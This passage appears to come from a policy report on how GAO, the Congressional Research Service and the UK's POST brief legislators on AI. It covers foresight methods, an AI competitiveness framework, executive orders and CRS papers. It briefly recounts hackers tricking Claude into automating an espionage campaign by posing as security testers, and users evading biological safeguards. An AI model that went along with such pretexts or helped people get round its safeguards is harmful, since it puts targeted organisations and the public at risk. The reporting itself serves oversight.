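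That is a sensible objection, but GAO's alternative depends on the judgement of a few people. GAO says it did not try to be exhaustive. It does not list the technologies its staff considered and dropped, so an outsider cannot tell whether they choose well or what they tend to miss.

Once it had its three subjects for 2026, GAO reviewed scientific literature, consulted specialists inside the agency and interviewed 11 experts, up from five for the first report. In 2024 it also consulted Fellows of the Center for Strategic Foresight, and the head of the planning office signed the foreword with the Chief Scientist. The Chief Scientist alone signed the 2026 foreword, which does not mention the Fellows. The second report therefore drew on more people who know the technologies, but perhaps on fewer who specialise in foresight.

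GAO sorts what it finds under five headings, whose initials spell STEER: social, technological, environmental, economic and regulatory. The headings serve as a checklist, since an engineer writing about robots will naturally think of sensors and software but might forget who is liable when a robot injures someone. The possible implications GAO lists for two of the 2026 subjects include the following.

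| STEER heading | General-purpose robots | Removal of orbital debris |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Privacy; public trust in robots that make moral decisions | Failures of satellite services; a false belief that the problem is solved |
| Technological | Whether people can steer the robots' software | Current methods work only on large objects that are not tumbling |
| Environmental | Power and water for computing; disposal of contaminated parts | Effects on the atmosphere; danger to people on the ground |
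| Economic | Job losses and retraining; fragile supply chains | Higher insurance premiums; little incentive for any one company to pay |
| Regulatory | Liability for misuse; safety standards and certification | Property rights over debris; disposal deadlines that differ between regulators |

GAO then writes a scenario for each technology and works out what it would mean for policymakers. In the debris scenario, spacefaring nations remove five to ten large dead objects a year, mostly with robotic arms. This keeps the total mass of debris in the busiest orbits, 400 to 800 kilometres up, at its 2025 level. Small and tumbling pieces still can't be removed, more satellites fail without warning, and insurance becomes more expensive. Satellite companies can still operate, but a single accident could start a cascade of collisions.

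GAO took the figure of five to ten from studies which found that removing at least five defunct spacecraft a year would slow the growth of debris. This is a scenario rather than a forecast, because GAO does not estimate how likely nations are to remove that many.

The chapters on debris and robots each have only one scenario, but in the 2024 chapter on gene editing, GAO described three levels of availability. At the lowest, treatments stay rare and expensive; the approved treatment for sickle cell disease cost $2.2 million per patient. At the highest, costs fall so far that insurers prefer a one-time cure to a lifetime of drugs. A busy member of Congress may well mistake a single scenario for GAO's forecast, while three scenarios show which conclusions depend on how things turn out.

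### Robots, but not the models behind them

Neither edition has a chapter on frontier AI. The closest is the 2026 chapter on general-purpose robots, where GAO discusses large AI models as software for robots.

Older robots have separate programs for perceiving, planning and moving, each written for a particular task. Developers can now replace some of these with existing AI models. In GAO's example, someone asks a robot to bring the coffee from the table. A vision-language model, which connects images with words, identifies the cup and the glass of soda next to it. A large language model then breaks the job into steps, such as picking up the cup and avoiding the glass. The robot may still fail, because neither model was built for robots and the plan may not account for a slipping grip. Passing information between the models also takes time, and someone may move the cup before the arm reaches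 it.

Researchers have tried to solve these problems by training a single vision-language-action model, which takes in images and instructions and directly produces movements. If the cup moves, the robot can adjust its reach. GAO reports that robots using recent models of this type have cleaned kitchens and bedrooms with unfamiliar layouts.

A robot that runs on such models also has their faults. GAO lists the difficulty of aligning their behavior with human values, possible bias, and people's incomplete understanding of how the models produce their outputs. A robot that hallucinates might fail to detect a person in its way. GAO considers these problems especially dangerous if people lose control of the underlying AI.

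Nobody can test a robot everywhere it may have to work, so GAO suggests ways to monitor and stop it. Policymakers could encourage an "observability framework", software that collects data from every part of a robot so people can find out why it did something and shut it down quickly. They could also specify when a robot must wait for a person to confirm each step, such as when it is repairing a pipeline.

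GAO writes that robots will be able to adapt to new tasks if the field continues on its current trajectory. Much of that depends on progress in AI models, and GAO does not examine how fast or how far that progress will go. The same is true of the other two subjects, where AI helps to decode brain signals and could help to predict collisions in orbit. GAO's foreword describes AI as informing progress in all three fields.

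GAO does not explain why frontier AI has no chapter of its own. Its selection method is probably part of the reason, since by 2026 few technologies had attracted more popular attention. But the next ten years of a well-known technology can still be very uncertain. In its project entry in EPTA's *Science and Technology Trends* (2025), GAO gave AI as an example of a tool that develops at a rate and in directions that are hard to react to. That is a good reason to write AI scenarios too. Neither edition gives members a scenario in which AI agents do months of skilled work unaided.

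### A framework for comparing nations

In May 2026, after almost two years of work, GAO published its AI competitiveness framework (GAO-26-107624). Two Democratic senators, Martin Heinrich and Charles Schumer, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, had asked for a way to evaluate how the United States compares with other nations in AI. The framework gives analysts in government, universities and elsewhere instructions for ranking nations, but it doesn't include a ranking.

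GAO calls a nation competitive if it performs as well as or better than others on a chosen indicator. GAO distinguishes between developing AI and deploying it, because a nation that builds few models can still do well by using AI widely.

The work has four steps. First, analysts choose the outcome that policymakers care about, such as higher productivity, better health care or influence on global standards. They should also consider unwanted effects, including job losses, greater demand for electricity and cyberattacks on AI systems. Second, they choose indicators for the outcome. Third, they analyze data, and fourth, they draw up policy options and write the final product.

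Starting with the outcome matters because there are far too many possible indicators. GAO collected a long list from seven existing indices, which use data from outside GAO. Some of the indicators, such as the reliability of the postal service, have little obvious connection with AI. GAO groups the indicators under four pillars, each with several subpillars.

| Pillar | Subpillars | Example of a driver | Example of a signal |
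|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | Research and development; software; hardware; data; digital infrastructure | Investment in research | Notable AI models |
| Human capital | Workforce; education; human capital mobility | Training that gives workers new skills | Number of AI professionals |
| Governance | Collaboration and partnerships; laws, regulations and policies; responsible practices; vision and leadership | Taking part in international standards bodies | Number of AI laws passed |
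| Economy | Business environment; investment and financing; business activities | Business incubators for AI start-ups | Exports of AI goods and services |

A *driver* is an indicator of actions or conditions that cause or enable an outcome, and a *signal* is an indicator of progress towards it. If the outcome is a stronger AI industry, money for research is a driver and the resulting patents are a signal. GAO tells analysts to look to the drivers when they develop policy options, because a government can fund research directly but cannot mandate good inventions.

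In practice, the distinction is less clear. The number of AI researchers, for instance, can be a driver of research or a signal of how strong the workforce is. A more serious problem is that calling something a driver is a claim about cause and effect, and analysts following the four steps take that claim from literature and experts without having to test it for the nation they are studying. GAO notes that retraining workers may not make a nation more competitive if it is using AI to make up for an ageing or shrinking workforce. Analysts who overlooked this could find that such a nation offers little retraining and suggest a programme that would not make it more competitive.

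### From raw data to a ranking

GAO illustrates the steps with a made-up example in which policymakers want to know how their nation compares with others in helping companies export AI. Analysts decide to rank nations by their influence on global AI standards, because shared standards make it easier for systems from different countries to work together.

The analysts then run into a problem with each indicator. Only full members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) can vote on its standards, so the analysts measure the level of participation instead of membership alone. They find no data on spending for AI research alone, so they use research spending of all kinds as a share of the economy. They also can't find a complete count of people with certificates in AI standards. They consider using efforts to train public employees in responsible AI as a proxy, but there is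 no data on this for most of the nations on one continent.

These difficulties are invented, but real analysts would face similar ones. Some experts warned GAO that data sources on AI competitiveness can overrepresent the United States. Figures from professional networking sites, for example, may miss many workers who do not use English, so an American lead on such a measure could partly reflect who fills in online profiles.

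Analysts also have to put the indicators on a common scale, often from zero to one, and this can hide differences between nations. Suppose three nations hold 10, 20 and 1,000 AI patents. If the lowest count becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, the middle one becomes about 0.01. The first two nations then score almost the same, although one has twice as many patents as the other.

Next, the analysts combine the scores, and their method can determine which nation ranks first. Some methods let strength on one indicator make up for weakness on another, while others require a nation to do reasonably well on both. GAO gives the example of a nation with strong research investment but few AI researchers. Its report includes no figures for this example, so the numbers here are illustrative.

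| | Research investment | AI researchers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation A | 0.9 | 0.2 | (0.9 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.55 | √(0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.42 |
| Nation B | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.50 | √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.50 |

The arithmetic mean puts A first and the geometric mean puts B first. The arithmetic mean makes sense if money can make up for a shortage of people, perhaps because the nation can hire them abroad. The geometric mean makes sense if money and people are each of little use without the other.

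The ranking also depends on the weights. A stays ahead if research investment counts for more than about 43% of the total weight with the arithmetic mean, or more than about 61% with the geometric mean. Between those two figures, the choice of mean determines whether A comes first.

GAO tells analysts to test for this. In an uncertainty analysis, they try different indicators, scales, weights and ways of combining them, and see how much the results vary. In a sensitivity analysis, they find out which of these choices affect the results most. They should also publish the separate scores behind each total and pay more attention to large gaps than to small ones. A member of Congress can apply this advice to any ranking of nations in AI by asking whether the order would stay the same under a different but reasonable method.

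### Whom GAO asked

GAO checked its choice of factors with a modified version of the Delphi method, in which researchers survey experts, show them the results and ask again to find where they agree. GAO identified more than 200 experts, and 57 answered its survey. They suggested outcomes, rated the importance of factors that GAO had found in the literature, and named the three subpillars that mattered most for development and for deployment. For development, research came first by a wide margin, followed by data. Opinion on deployment was more evenly divided, so analysts will have less expert agreement to justify the weights they use for it.

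In June 2025, GAO held four online meetings instead of a second survey. Each meeting covered one pillar, and 24 experts took part in total. GAO showed them its analysis of the first survey and asked them to validate the findings. Experts can explain their reasons more easily in a meeting than on a form, but they may also defer to a confident speaker, and asking them to validate findings probably encourages them to agree.

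GAO lists all 24 participants with their affiliations. Six worked for companies: the chipmaker Nvidia, the AI developer Anthropic, Microsoft, the defence firm Lockheed Martin, the government contractor Leidos and the consultancy Oxford Insights. Seven were at universities, including the economist Claudia Goldin of Harvard. Five came from think tanks and other non-profits, two of them from the Brookings Institution. The rest came from the National Science Foundation, the Census Bureau, the Department of Defense, the Pacific Northwest Laboratory, the International Monetary Fund and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

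This group is fairly broad for a study of national economies and policy, but it would be poorly suited to predicting what AI will be able to do. Nobody on the list worked for OpenAI or Google, or for Epoch AI or METR, two research groups that measure and forecast AI progress. GAO says the participants generally gave their own views rather than their employers', and that their comments should not be taken to represent the rest of the field.

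Three of the participants had also helped to write indices from which GAO took its example indicators: Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Pablo Fuentes Nettel of Oxford Insights and Florence Jaumotte of the International Monetary Fund. They were obvious people to ask, but when they say the usual factors are important, they are partly confirming their own earlier work. GAO screened all 24 participants for conflicts of interest and found none, but this doesn't show that their opinions are independent of the literature.

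### National standing is not a forecast

The framework compares nations with one another, so its results can stay the same even if the technology changes completely. Suppose one nation has produced 40 notable AI models and its rival 20, and two years later the totals are 80 and 40. The first nation still leads by two to one, and the count would not show it even if the newer models could do a week's work where the older ones managed an hour's.

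GAO acknowledges this limit, saying that the framework is for broadly assessing trends in AI rather than measuring changes in particular organisations' software or hardware. A few of the suggested indicators relate more closely to what models can do, but they still describe present or past models. Examples include contributions to the best-performing models on public leaderboards and the computing power that developers used to train notable models.

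Analysts can repeat an assessment every year and look for trends, which GAO lists among the intended uses. Extending a trend into the future would give them a projection rather than a forecast, and they would have to assume whether the trend will continue. GAO gives no method for choosing that assumption.

Knowing how the US ranks against other countries helps Congress with some decisions, such as how to attract foreign researchers or support American exporters. But a committee would learn almost nothing from that ranking about when an AI agent could attack a power grid without human help.

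It is unclear whether anyone has applied the framework since May 2026. Edwards (2026), in *GAO Unveils Framework to Assess AI Competitiveness*, described its contents a week after publication and reported no use of it. GAO's own worked example is hypothetical. Analysts could still have used the framework in work they did not publish.

### What the 2027–2032 strategic plan promises

GAO may itself become one of the first users. Under its strategic plan for 2027 to 2032, released on 16 October 2026, it intends to assess international competitiveness in AI, among other subjects, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Targets AI, Cybersecurity Oversight in New Strategic Plan*. It also plans to evaluate the risks of federal AI use and whether AI policies and regulation are effective. Its national security subjects include hostile uses of AI, autonomous systems and decisions people make with AI's help.

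In the plan, GAO also says it wants to help Congress "anticipate emerging science and technology trends, opportunities, and risks, including artificial intelligence", according to FedScoop's *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*. It intends to explain the policy implications of new technologies through technology assessments, which it already produces. The plan makes AI a stated priority for GAO's forward-looking work but does not commit the agency to making forecasts.

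GAO makes one prediction in the plan, that "emerging technology will reshape jobs and employment". This is very likely to be right, partly because it gives no date and no measure of how much reshaping would count. A testable version might give the share of office jobs that will disappear by 2032.

GAO says it will report on its progress every year, but its promise to anticipate AI may be harder to measure than its other goals. The agency put the financial benefits of its work in fiscal 2026 at $62.5 billion. Such a measure suits audits, because an agency that stops a wasteful payment saves a definite sum. An early warning about AI may produce no measurable savings, even if Congress acts on it and avoids a serious problem.

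The plan will also depend on staff. GAO wants to hire faster in AI, data science and cybersecurity and to train its current staff. FedScoop reports that departures have badly affected the agency's information technology unit. In March 2026 Jennifer Franks, who directs GAO's Center for Enhanced Cybersecurity, said that GAO was still modernising its own systems but that limited resources had forced it to choose its priorities more carefully.

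## How the Congressional Research Service explains frontier AI

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) relies mainly on existing documents, whereas GAO collects much of its own evidence on AI by interviewing developers, surveying experts and auditing agencies. CRS analysts read laws, court rulings, government policies and research, and explain what they mean for decisions Congress may face. In 2026 those decisions included whether to require tests of frontier models before release, and whether to limit the Pentagon's power to exclude an AI company from its contracts.

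### From a question to a published paper

A committee or member may ask CRS for a paper, or an analyst may start one because Congress is likely to need it. By law CRS works only for Congress, but others also read its published papers. Peru's Congress, for example, translated one on AI agents into Spanish as *Inteligencia artificial agéntica y ciberataques* (2026).

For a new executive order, the analyst then lists what each agency has to do and by when, compares the order with earlier policy, and looks for gaps. A longer paper takes much more reading. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites statutes, bills, budget office memoranda, academic articles, think-tank papers and news reports in more than 160 footnotes.

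Colleagues and managers inside CRS review the draft before publication. GAO also asks agencies and outside experts to comment on its drafts and reports how it responded, but CRS's AI papers include no such responses. That probably saves time, but it leaves CRS's own reviewers to catch mistakes, and they sometimes miss one. The first version of CRS's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), published in May, dated a report by the UK AI Security Institute to December 2024, a year too early. CRS corrected the date in a later version.

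Most of the papers end with considerations for Congress. CRS writes that Congress "might consider" an action or "may choose to" take it, and often includes the option of changing nothing. Where people disagree, the analyst usually reports each side without deciding between them. Members of both parties can therefore use the same paper, but the analyst still chooses which questions to raise, and that choice can favour one side.

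CRS publishes in several formats. The table shows how often each appears in CRS's list of its AI products, which it updated on 20 November 2026.

| Format | What it is for | Titles on the AI list | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | A full-length account of a subject, with footnotes | 19 | *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 27 pages |
| In Focus | A two-page briefing on one subject | 27 | *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* |
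| Insight | A short paper, often about a recent event | 7 | *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* |
| Legal Sidebar | A short analysis of a legal question | 8 | *Artificial Intelligence Safety Collaboration and Antitrust Law* |
| Video | A recorded seminar or interview, sometimes also a podcast | 13 | *Agentic AI and Cyberattacks* |
| Infographic | A diagram or chart | 1 | *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Taxonomy* |

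CRS used two of these formats for the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology on 27 February 2026. Two weeks later CRS published an Insight, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), and updated it in April. CRS published the In Focus paper in May and has revised it at least twice. That paper covers the dispute's effects on innovation and competition.

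### Seventy-five titles, none on timelines

The November list has 75 titles in 12 categories, counting a podcast together with its video.

| Category | Titles | Example of a subject |
|---|---|---|
| Overview of technology and regulation | 13 | Chatbots as companions |
| Defence and national security | 12 | Removing Chinese AI models from federal agencies |
| Infrastructure | 10 | Data centres and water |
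| Generative AI | 7 | Copyright |
| Economics and labour | 7 | AI skills training |
| Biological sciences | 5 | Biosecurity |
| Finance | 5 | Derivatives markets |
| Health care | 5 | Regulation of medical devices that use AI |
| Facial recognition and biometrics | 4 | Use by police |
| Patents and intellectual property | 3 | Which inventions qualify for a patent |
| Elections | 2 | Campaign finance |
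| Right of publicity | 2 | Unauthorised copies of a person's voice or likeness |

These counts are only a rough guide. CRS describes the list as a selection of products that focus primarily on AI, but the list includes papers on robocalls and on federal research funding in general. A 27-page report and a short video also each count as one product.

None of the titles is about AI timelines (estimates of when AI will reach some level of ability) or artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most mental work. None contains the word "frontier". The categories mostly follow areas in which Congress already legislates, such as defence, finance and health. That suits the committees that cover those areas, but no single committee is responsible for the question of how capable AI will be in five years.

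The list also changes with policy. CRS's February 2025 list had a separate category for papers on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump had rescinded that January. By November 2026, that category was gone and the list included a paper on a new order from President Trump. CRS updates the list irregularly, according to a library catalogue.

CRS's knowledge of AI depends quite heavily on a few people. Laurie Harris, an analyst in science and technology policy, is named on 11 of the 75 titles, including five of the seven about generative AI. Kelley Sayler is named on another eight, mostly about defence. The true numbers may be higher, since CRS names only the first author for many titles.

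CRS covers more subjects than the titles of its papers may suggest. Its paper on AI agents and cyberattacks mentions AGI, its biosecurity paper mentions loss of control, and its regulation report quotes Stanford researchers who warn of "existential or unacceptable risk". In each case, CRS is reporting what someone else has written, proposed or enacted.

### A voluntary review of frontier models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on the security of advanced AI, on 2 June 2026. Five weeks later, CRS explained it in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order requires agencies to develop classified tests of AI systems' ability to carry out or prevent cyberattacks. The results determine which systems are "covered frontier models". Companies can then choose to give the government 30 days to examine a new model before releasing it to other trusted partners, such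 as operators of critical infrastructure.

Much of the paper lists nine tasks, the agencies responsible and any deadlines. Five were due by 2 July, including a clearinghouse for information on AI-related vulnerabilities. Three more were due by 1 August, including the tests and the voluntary review. The last, giving priority to prosecuting cybercrime that uses AI, has no deadline. A congressional committee could use this list in a hearing to ask each agency what it has done. CRS published the paper a week after the first deadline but did not report whether the agencies had met it.

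CRS points out that the voluntary review could fail if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. The government would also collect sensitive details about models and vulnerabilities in its own systems, which could attract hackers. Companies would benefit from closer cooperation on security, but they may face harder questions about their training data and red-teaming results.

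The paper also places the order within what CRS sees as a recent shift in US policy from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. This shift affects what the government will examine, since a model that gives dangerous medical advice could pass a review that covers only hacking.

CRS raises three main issues for Congress. The first is the gaps in the order, which doesn't define a covered frontier model, provides no new money, and leaves unclear who should do some of the technical work. The second is whether Congress should keep the voluntary approach or require testing before release. Finally, CRS suggests comparing the order with a much more forceful action by the same administration. Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted access to two of Anthropic's models.

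The paper contains almost no evidence of what frontier models can do. CRS mentions that one Anthropic model showed advanced cyber capabilities, but cites no test results. A two-page guide to an order may not need test results, but a member of Congress deciding between voluntary and compulsory testing would want to know how dangerous the models are. The classified tests may not help much with a public debate. GAO reported in November that there are no widely accepted criteria for measuring generative AI's cyber abilities, so Congress has reason to ask how the agencies chose their criteria.

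### The disputes with Anthropic

In the October 2026 version of its In Focus paper on Anthropic, CRS explains two disputes. The first began in contract negotiations with the Pentagon, when Anthropic asked for two exceptions to the military's use of Claude. One was for fully autonomous weapons, because Anthropic considered current models too unreliable. The other was for mass surveillance of Americans, which it said would violate their rights. After the president's directive in February, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, and Anthropic sued in two courts.

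By October the courts had reached different results under different laws. A federal judge in California struck down one designation in August, along with an instruction that defence contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, so the Pentagon could still remove Anthropic's products from its own systems. CRS is especially useful in situations like this, because a member who had read only about the August ruling might have thought that the company had won.

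In a separate dispute, the Commerce Department required Anthropic on 12 June to keep all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. According to CRS, the sudden loss of the models reportedly led other countries to renew their efforts to rely less on American technology.

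CRS reports evidence on both sides of whether the government's actions could seriously harm Anthropic. The company said they were harming it irreparably. But its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, while its annual revenue, estimated from recent months, was $14 billion in February and more than $47 billion in May. The full contract was therefore about 1.4% of annual revenue at the February rate and 0.4% at the May rate. These figures exclude business that Anthropic might lose from government contractors, and CRS had noted in May that nobody outside the company knew how much that was.

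CRS's evidence on the models' abilities comes partly from Anthropic. In April, the company gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to only about 50 partners because, it said, the model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. CRS also cites the UK AI Security Institute's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025. The Institute found that safeguards were improving but that there were still "vulnerabilities in every system" it had tested.

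The British finding is independent, but it only partly answers the question CRS uses it to illustrate. The Institute tested how well models resist misuse, not whether they are reliable enough to select targets. A model that no one can trick may still mistake a bus for a military truck. In May, CRS had also cited Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, a yearly collection of data on AI, for the statement that complex reasoning remained a challenge. The index was a year old by then, and CRS later dropped the reference.

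CRS says Congress could examine how much authority the Pentagon has to make such designations, or pass laws on sensitive uses of AI such as public surveillance. Congress could also wait for an agreement or further court rulings. CRS endorsed none of these options, as the trade publication MeriTalk reported.

The paper's closing questions are less neutral than its options. One is how government action "in response to a company's efforts to maintain safety measures" might affect the industry's work on safety. That wording comes close to accepting Anthropic's account of the dispute. The administration defends its designation as a lawful national security measure, and an official might have asked whether a supplier should be able to decide how the military uses what it buys. Both questions would be reasonable at a hearing, and CRS could have included both.

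### AI agents in cyberattacks

CRS first published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* in January 2026. The February version explains what AI agents are, how the Defense Department is using them and how attackers might use them. CRS took its definition of agentic AI from the technology company IBM.

Most of the examples of military use come from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon. DARPA's programmes include AI pilots for air combat and a planning tool that proposes courses of action to commanders. In its two-year AI Cyber Challenge, teams built systems that find and repair software flaws. DARPA reported that some of these systems fixed real flaws faster than human teams. DARPA was reporting on its own competition, but others can check whether a flaw has been fixed.

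The main example of an attack is an espionage campaign against around 30 organisations, which Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to hackers working for the Chinese state. The hackers tricked Claude into helping by pretending to work for a cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defences. According to Anthropic, they automated 80% to 90% of the campaign, and people made only strategic decisions, such as choosing targets and approving the theft of data.

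CRS calls this the first documented cyberattack orchestrated by AI, but notes that some researchers question how successful or autonomous it was. The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what Anthropic counted. If AI carries out 90 of a campaign's 100 steps, the hackers save a lot of work, but they may still need an expert for the other 10. Anthropic could see more of its users' activity than outsiders could, but it also had an interest in showing that it detects misuse.

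CRS also wrote that the hackers targeted the code behind Claude. It appears to have misunderstood the name Claude Code, which is the Anthropic programming tool the hackers used in the attack. The difference matters to legislators because stealing a model's code and misusing a product that anyone can buy call for different protections.

CRS also discusses AGI in this paper, describing it as a theoretical form of AI capable of human-level cognition. The annual defence law for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee. Among other tasks, the committee must analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of AI models that could lead to AGI, and report to Congress's defence committees by 31 January 2027. Congress has therefore asked the Pentagon for an official view of where frontier AI is heading. CRS explains the assignment and suggests that Congress consider what the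 findings mean for budgets and oversight, but it offers no estimate of its own.

CRS also asks whether the Pentagon is ready to detect attacks by AI agents, and whether companies should have to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. Some companies already do so voluntarily. According to Legis1, CRS updated the paper again in July. Legis1's summary still features the 2025 attack.

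### AI and biological weapons

In *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), CRS explains how AI tools that help design medicines might also help someone design a dangerous organism or toxin. Scientists can use AI to design a DNA sequence and then order the physical DNA from a company. Many of these companies screen orders for sequences of concern. CRS cites a warning from NIST, the federal standards agency, that current screening tools might not detect new sequences that AI has designed.

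CRS cautions that someone would still have to make the DNA and test whether it works, and that an AI design may turn out to be useless. It also reports that experts disagree about how much AI is speeding up biology. CRS says a model might give "uplift", an increase in a person's knowledge or skills, but reports no measurement of it. This is a serious gap because a model that saves a trained virologist a week is much less worrying than one that lets an amateur make a virus.

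CRS had more evidence that people get around the safeguards. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that some users had evaded its biological safeguards, including limits on access to its models from certain parts of the world. The company described these users as working scientists and did not say they meant harm. The case shows that the safeguards can fail, but not that anyone used a model to make a weapon.

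In the first version of the paper, published in July, CRS said it could not determine whether the White House had replaced two policies on biological research, as a 2025 executive order required. The White House then published a new policy on high-risk research later that month and one on DNA orders on 5 November. CRS had added both to its paper by 16 November. The second policy requires anyone with federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who check both the customer and the sequence.

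CRS notes that this policy puts duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on developers of AI models. A good argument for that choice is that a dangerous design does no harm until somebody makes it. But the policy covers only federally funded researchers, so someone with private money might still use a supplier that does not screen.

CRS also revised its description of the technology. In July it wrote that AI "could be used" to help design drugs, and in November that AI "is being used". CRS removed a quotation from the Nobel prize-winning chemist Jennifer Doudna, who had said in June that she did not see chatbots coming up with brand-new ideas. CRS doesn't mark such changes in the text, so a member who had read the July version would have to compare the two versions to notice them.

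CRS suggests that Congress could require DNA screening, write the new policies into law, or direct that the next official assessment of biological threats cover engineered organisms. Congress could also continue to leave the matter to the executive branch and monitor what the agencies do.

### DeepSeek and the choices on regulation

Reporting both sides works less well when a dispute is about facts. CRS's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the Chinese company whose models drew wide attention that year. According to CRS, DeepSeek's only funder is reportedly a hedge fund belonging to its chief executive. Some people say this has freed the company from pressure by outside investors, while others say the Chinese state subsidises and controls it. Both may be partly right, since a privately funded company can still receive subsidies or follow official orders.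 A member of Congress deciding whether agencies should use DeepSeek's models needs to know how strong the evidence is for each claim.

CRS connected DeepSeek with two policy questions in other papers. In April 2025, it noted concerns that the company stores American users' data abroad, and asked whether Congress should support US leadership through technical standards and cooperation with allies. In its regulation report two months later, CRS suggested that close ties between China's government and industry might help offset any harm regulation does to innovation there.

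The regulation report describes US, British, European and Chinese policy and sorts possible rules into three types. Congress can regulate the technology itself, for example by requiring developers of very large models to report their tests, regulate how people use AI across all sectors, or make separate rules for each sector, such as finance or health care. Since 2017, members had introduced hundreds of bills that mentioned AI, but by May 2025 fewer than 30 had become law, and none of those set up broad regulation.

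CRS then gives a wide range of options:

- keep the current approach and rely on agencies' existing powers
- ask GAO or the agencies themselves whether those powers are sufficient
- require impact assessments, outside audits or labels on AI-generated content
- support American developers with research funding, computing power or relaxed rules for supervised trials
- coordinate rules with other countries

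CRS gives arguments for and against many of the policy options for AI. Leaving AI to existing law avoids new costs for developers, but states will continue to pass their own laws, and a small company may struggle to comply with all of them. CRS also notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked senators in 2023 to create an agency to license the most capable models. Critics replied that licensing could keep start-ups and open-source developers out of the market.

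The report's most concrete evidence on frontier models is about the computing power developers use to train them. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more than any model had used at the time. By May 2025, one model, xAI's Grok-3, had passed that level, according to data CRS took from the research group Epoch AI. Many had passed the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, which is ten times lower.

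Models can quickly catch up with a fixed threshold, and CRS warns that rules tied to a technology may be too rigid. Computing power is also only an indirect measure of ability, because a developer with better methods or data may build a more capable model with the same number of operations. President Trump's 2026 order sets no such threshold and leaves agencies to decide which models qualify by testing their cyber capabilities, which are closer to the actual concern but much harder to measure.

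### Two versions of one overview

CRS updates its two-page introduction to generative AI to keep it current. It published the first version, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 9 June 2023, four days before GAO's first briefing on the subject. The fifth version, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is dated 2 April 2025.

| | June 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models named as examples | GPT-4, PaLM 2, Stable Diffusion | o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 |
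| Size of the largest models | Hundreds of billions of parameters | Hundreds of billions or trillions |
| Term for unexpected abilities | Capability overhang | Emergent abilities |
| Evidence of progress | GPT-3's translations; GPT-4's scores on exams and benchmarks | The AI Index's finding that models beat people on traditional English-language benchmarks |
| Cost of training | More than $4.6 million for GPT-3 | Millions to tens of millions of dollars |
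| Security risks | Flaws that spread from one model to the products built on it | The same, plus jailbreaks, prompt injection and data stored abroad |

Some replacements are newer examples, but CRS also added ideas that a legislator in 2023 would not have needed. The most important is the reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps and can try another approach when one fails. Companies began releasing such models in late 2024. Within months, CRS told Congress about them and noted that they still frequently made mistakes.

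The change of terms corrected a confusion. Both versions describe "emergent abilities", which appear as models get larger, whereas "capability overhang" usually means that a model has abilities its users have not discovered yet.

CRS changed its considerations for Congress much less. Both versions have the same five headings: bias and ethics, testing and transparency, effects on the economy and workers, research and competition, and oversight and regulation. In 2023, CRS asked whether Congress should support or require independent testing. It raised this again in 2025 and added that Congress might consider whether companies' assessments of their own models are adequate.

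Some of the newer evidence was already old when CRS used it. CRS cited the 2024 AI Index, although models had improved a great deal in the following year. Its cost estimate is also hard to reconcile with GAO's. In June 2024, GAO told Congress that training one large model could cost several hundred million dollars, roughly ten times the upper end of the range CRS gave ten months later. The difference may depend on what each figure includes, since buying tens of thousands of processors costs far more than using them for one training run. A member who wanted to know whether a university could afford to build a frontier model would need to ask both offices what they had counted.

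## How the UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology covers AI

CRS was on the fifth version of its generative AI overview by April 2025, but POST does not normally update a briefing when new information appears, although it may if it has the resources. A member who opens POST's overview of AI policy in December 2026 will probably be reading a text from January 2024, so the months of work before publication matter a great deal.

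### How POST makes a briefing

According to Bennett, before POST's staff choose topics, they send every proposal to Parliament's other research teams, who point out duplication and say whether the work would help, for instance, a committee. The shortlist then goes to the POST Board, which meets about four times a year. The Board's parliamentary members reflect the balance of the parties, and the national academies nominate its outside experts. POST announces the agreed projects on its website soon after the meeting.

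POST then issues a public call for contributions, which usually stays open for six to eight weeks and goes to every higher education institution in the UK. Anyone with relevant knowledge may reply. POST asks for links to published work and a short statement of expertise, and it cannot accept unpublished information. This rule makes sense, since readers need to be able to check POST's references. But it limits POST more on AI than on most subjects, because developers keep much of what they know about their newest models private.

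Most projects have one of POST's PhD fellows, whose 13 weeks in Parliament an outside research funder pays for. The fellow does much of the research and drafting, and a permanent member of staff supervises. Bennett gives this timetable for a POSTnote:

| Time | Work |
|---|---|
| Before week 1 | A librarian may search the literature in advance |
| Weeks 1–3 | Fellow and supervisor settle the scope and review the literature |
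| Weeks 2–5 | Fellow interviews up to 15 people |
| By week 8 | Fellow and supervisor finish the first draft |
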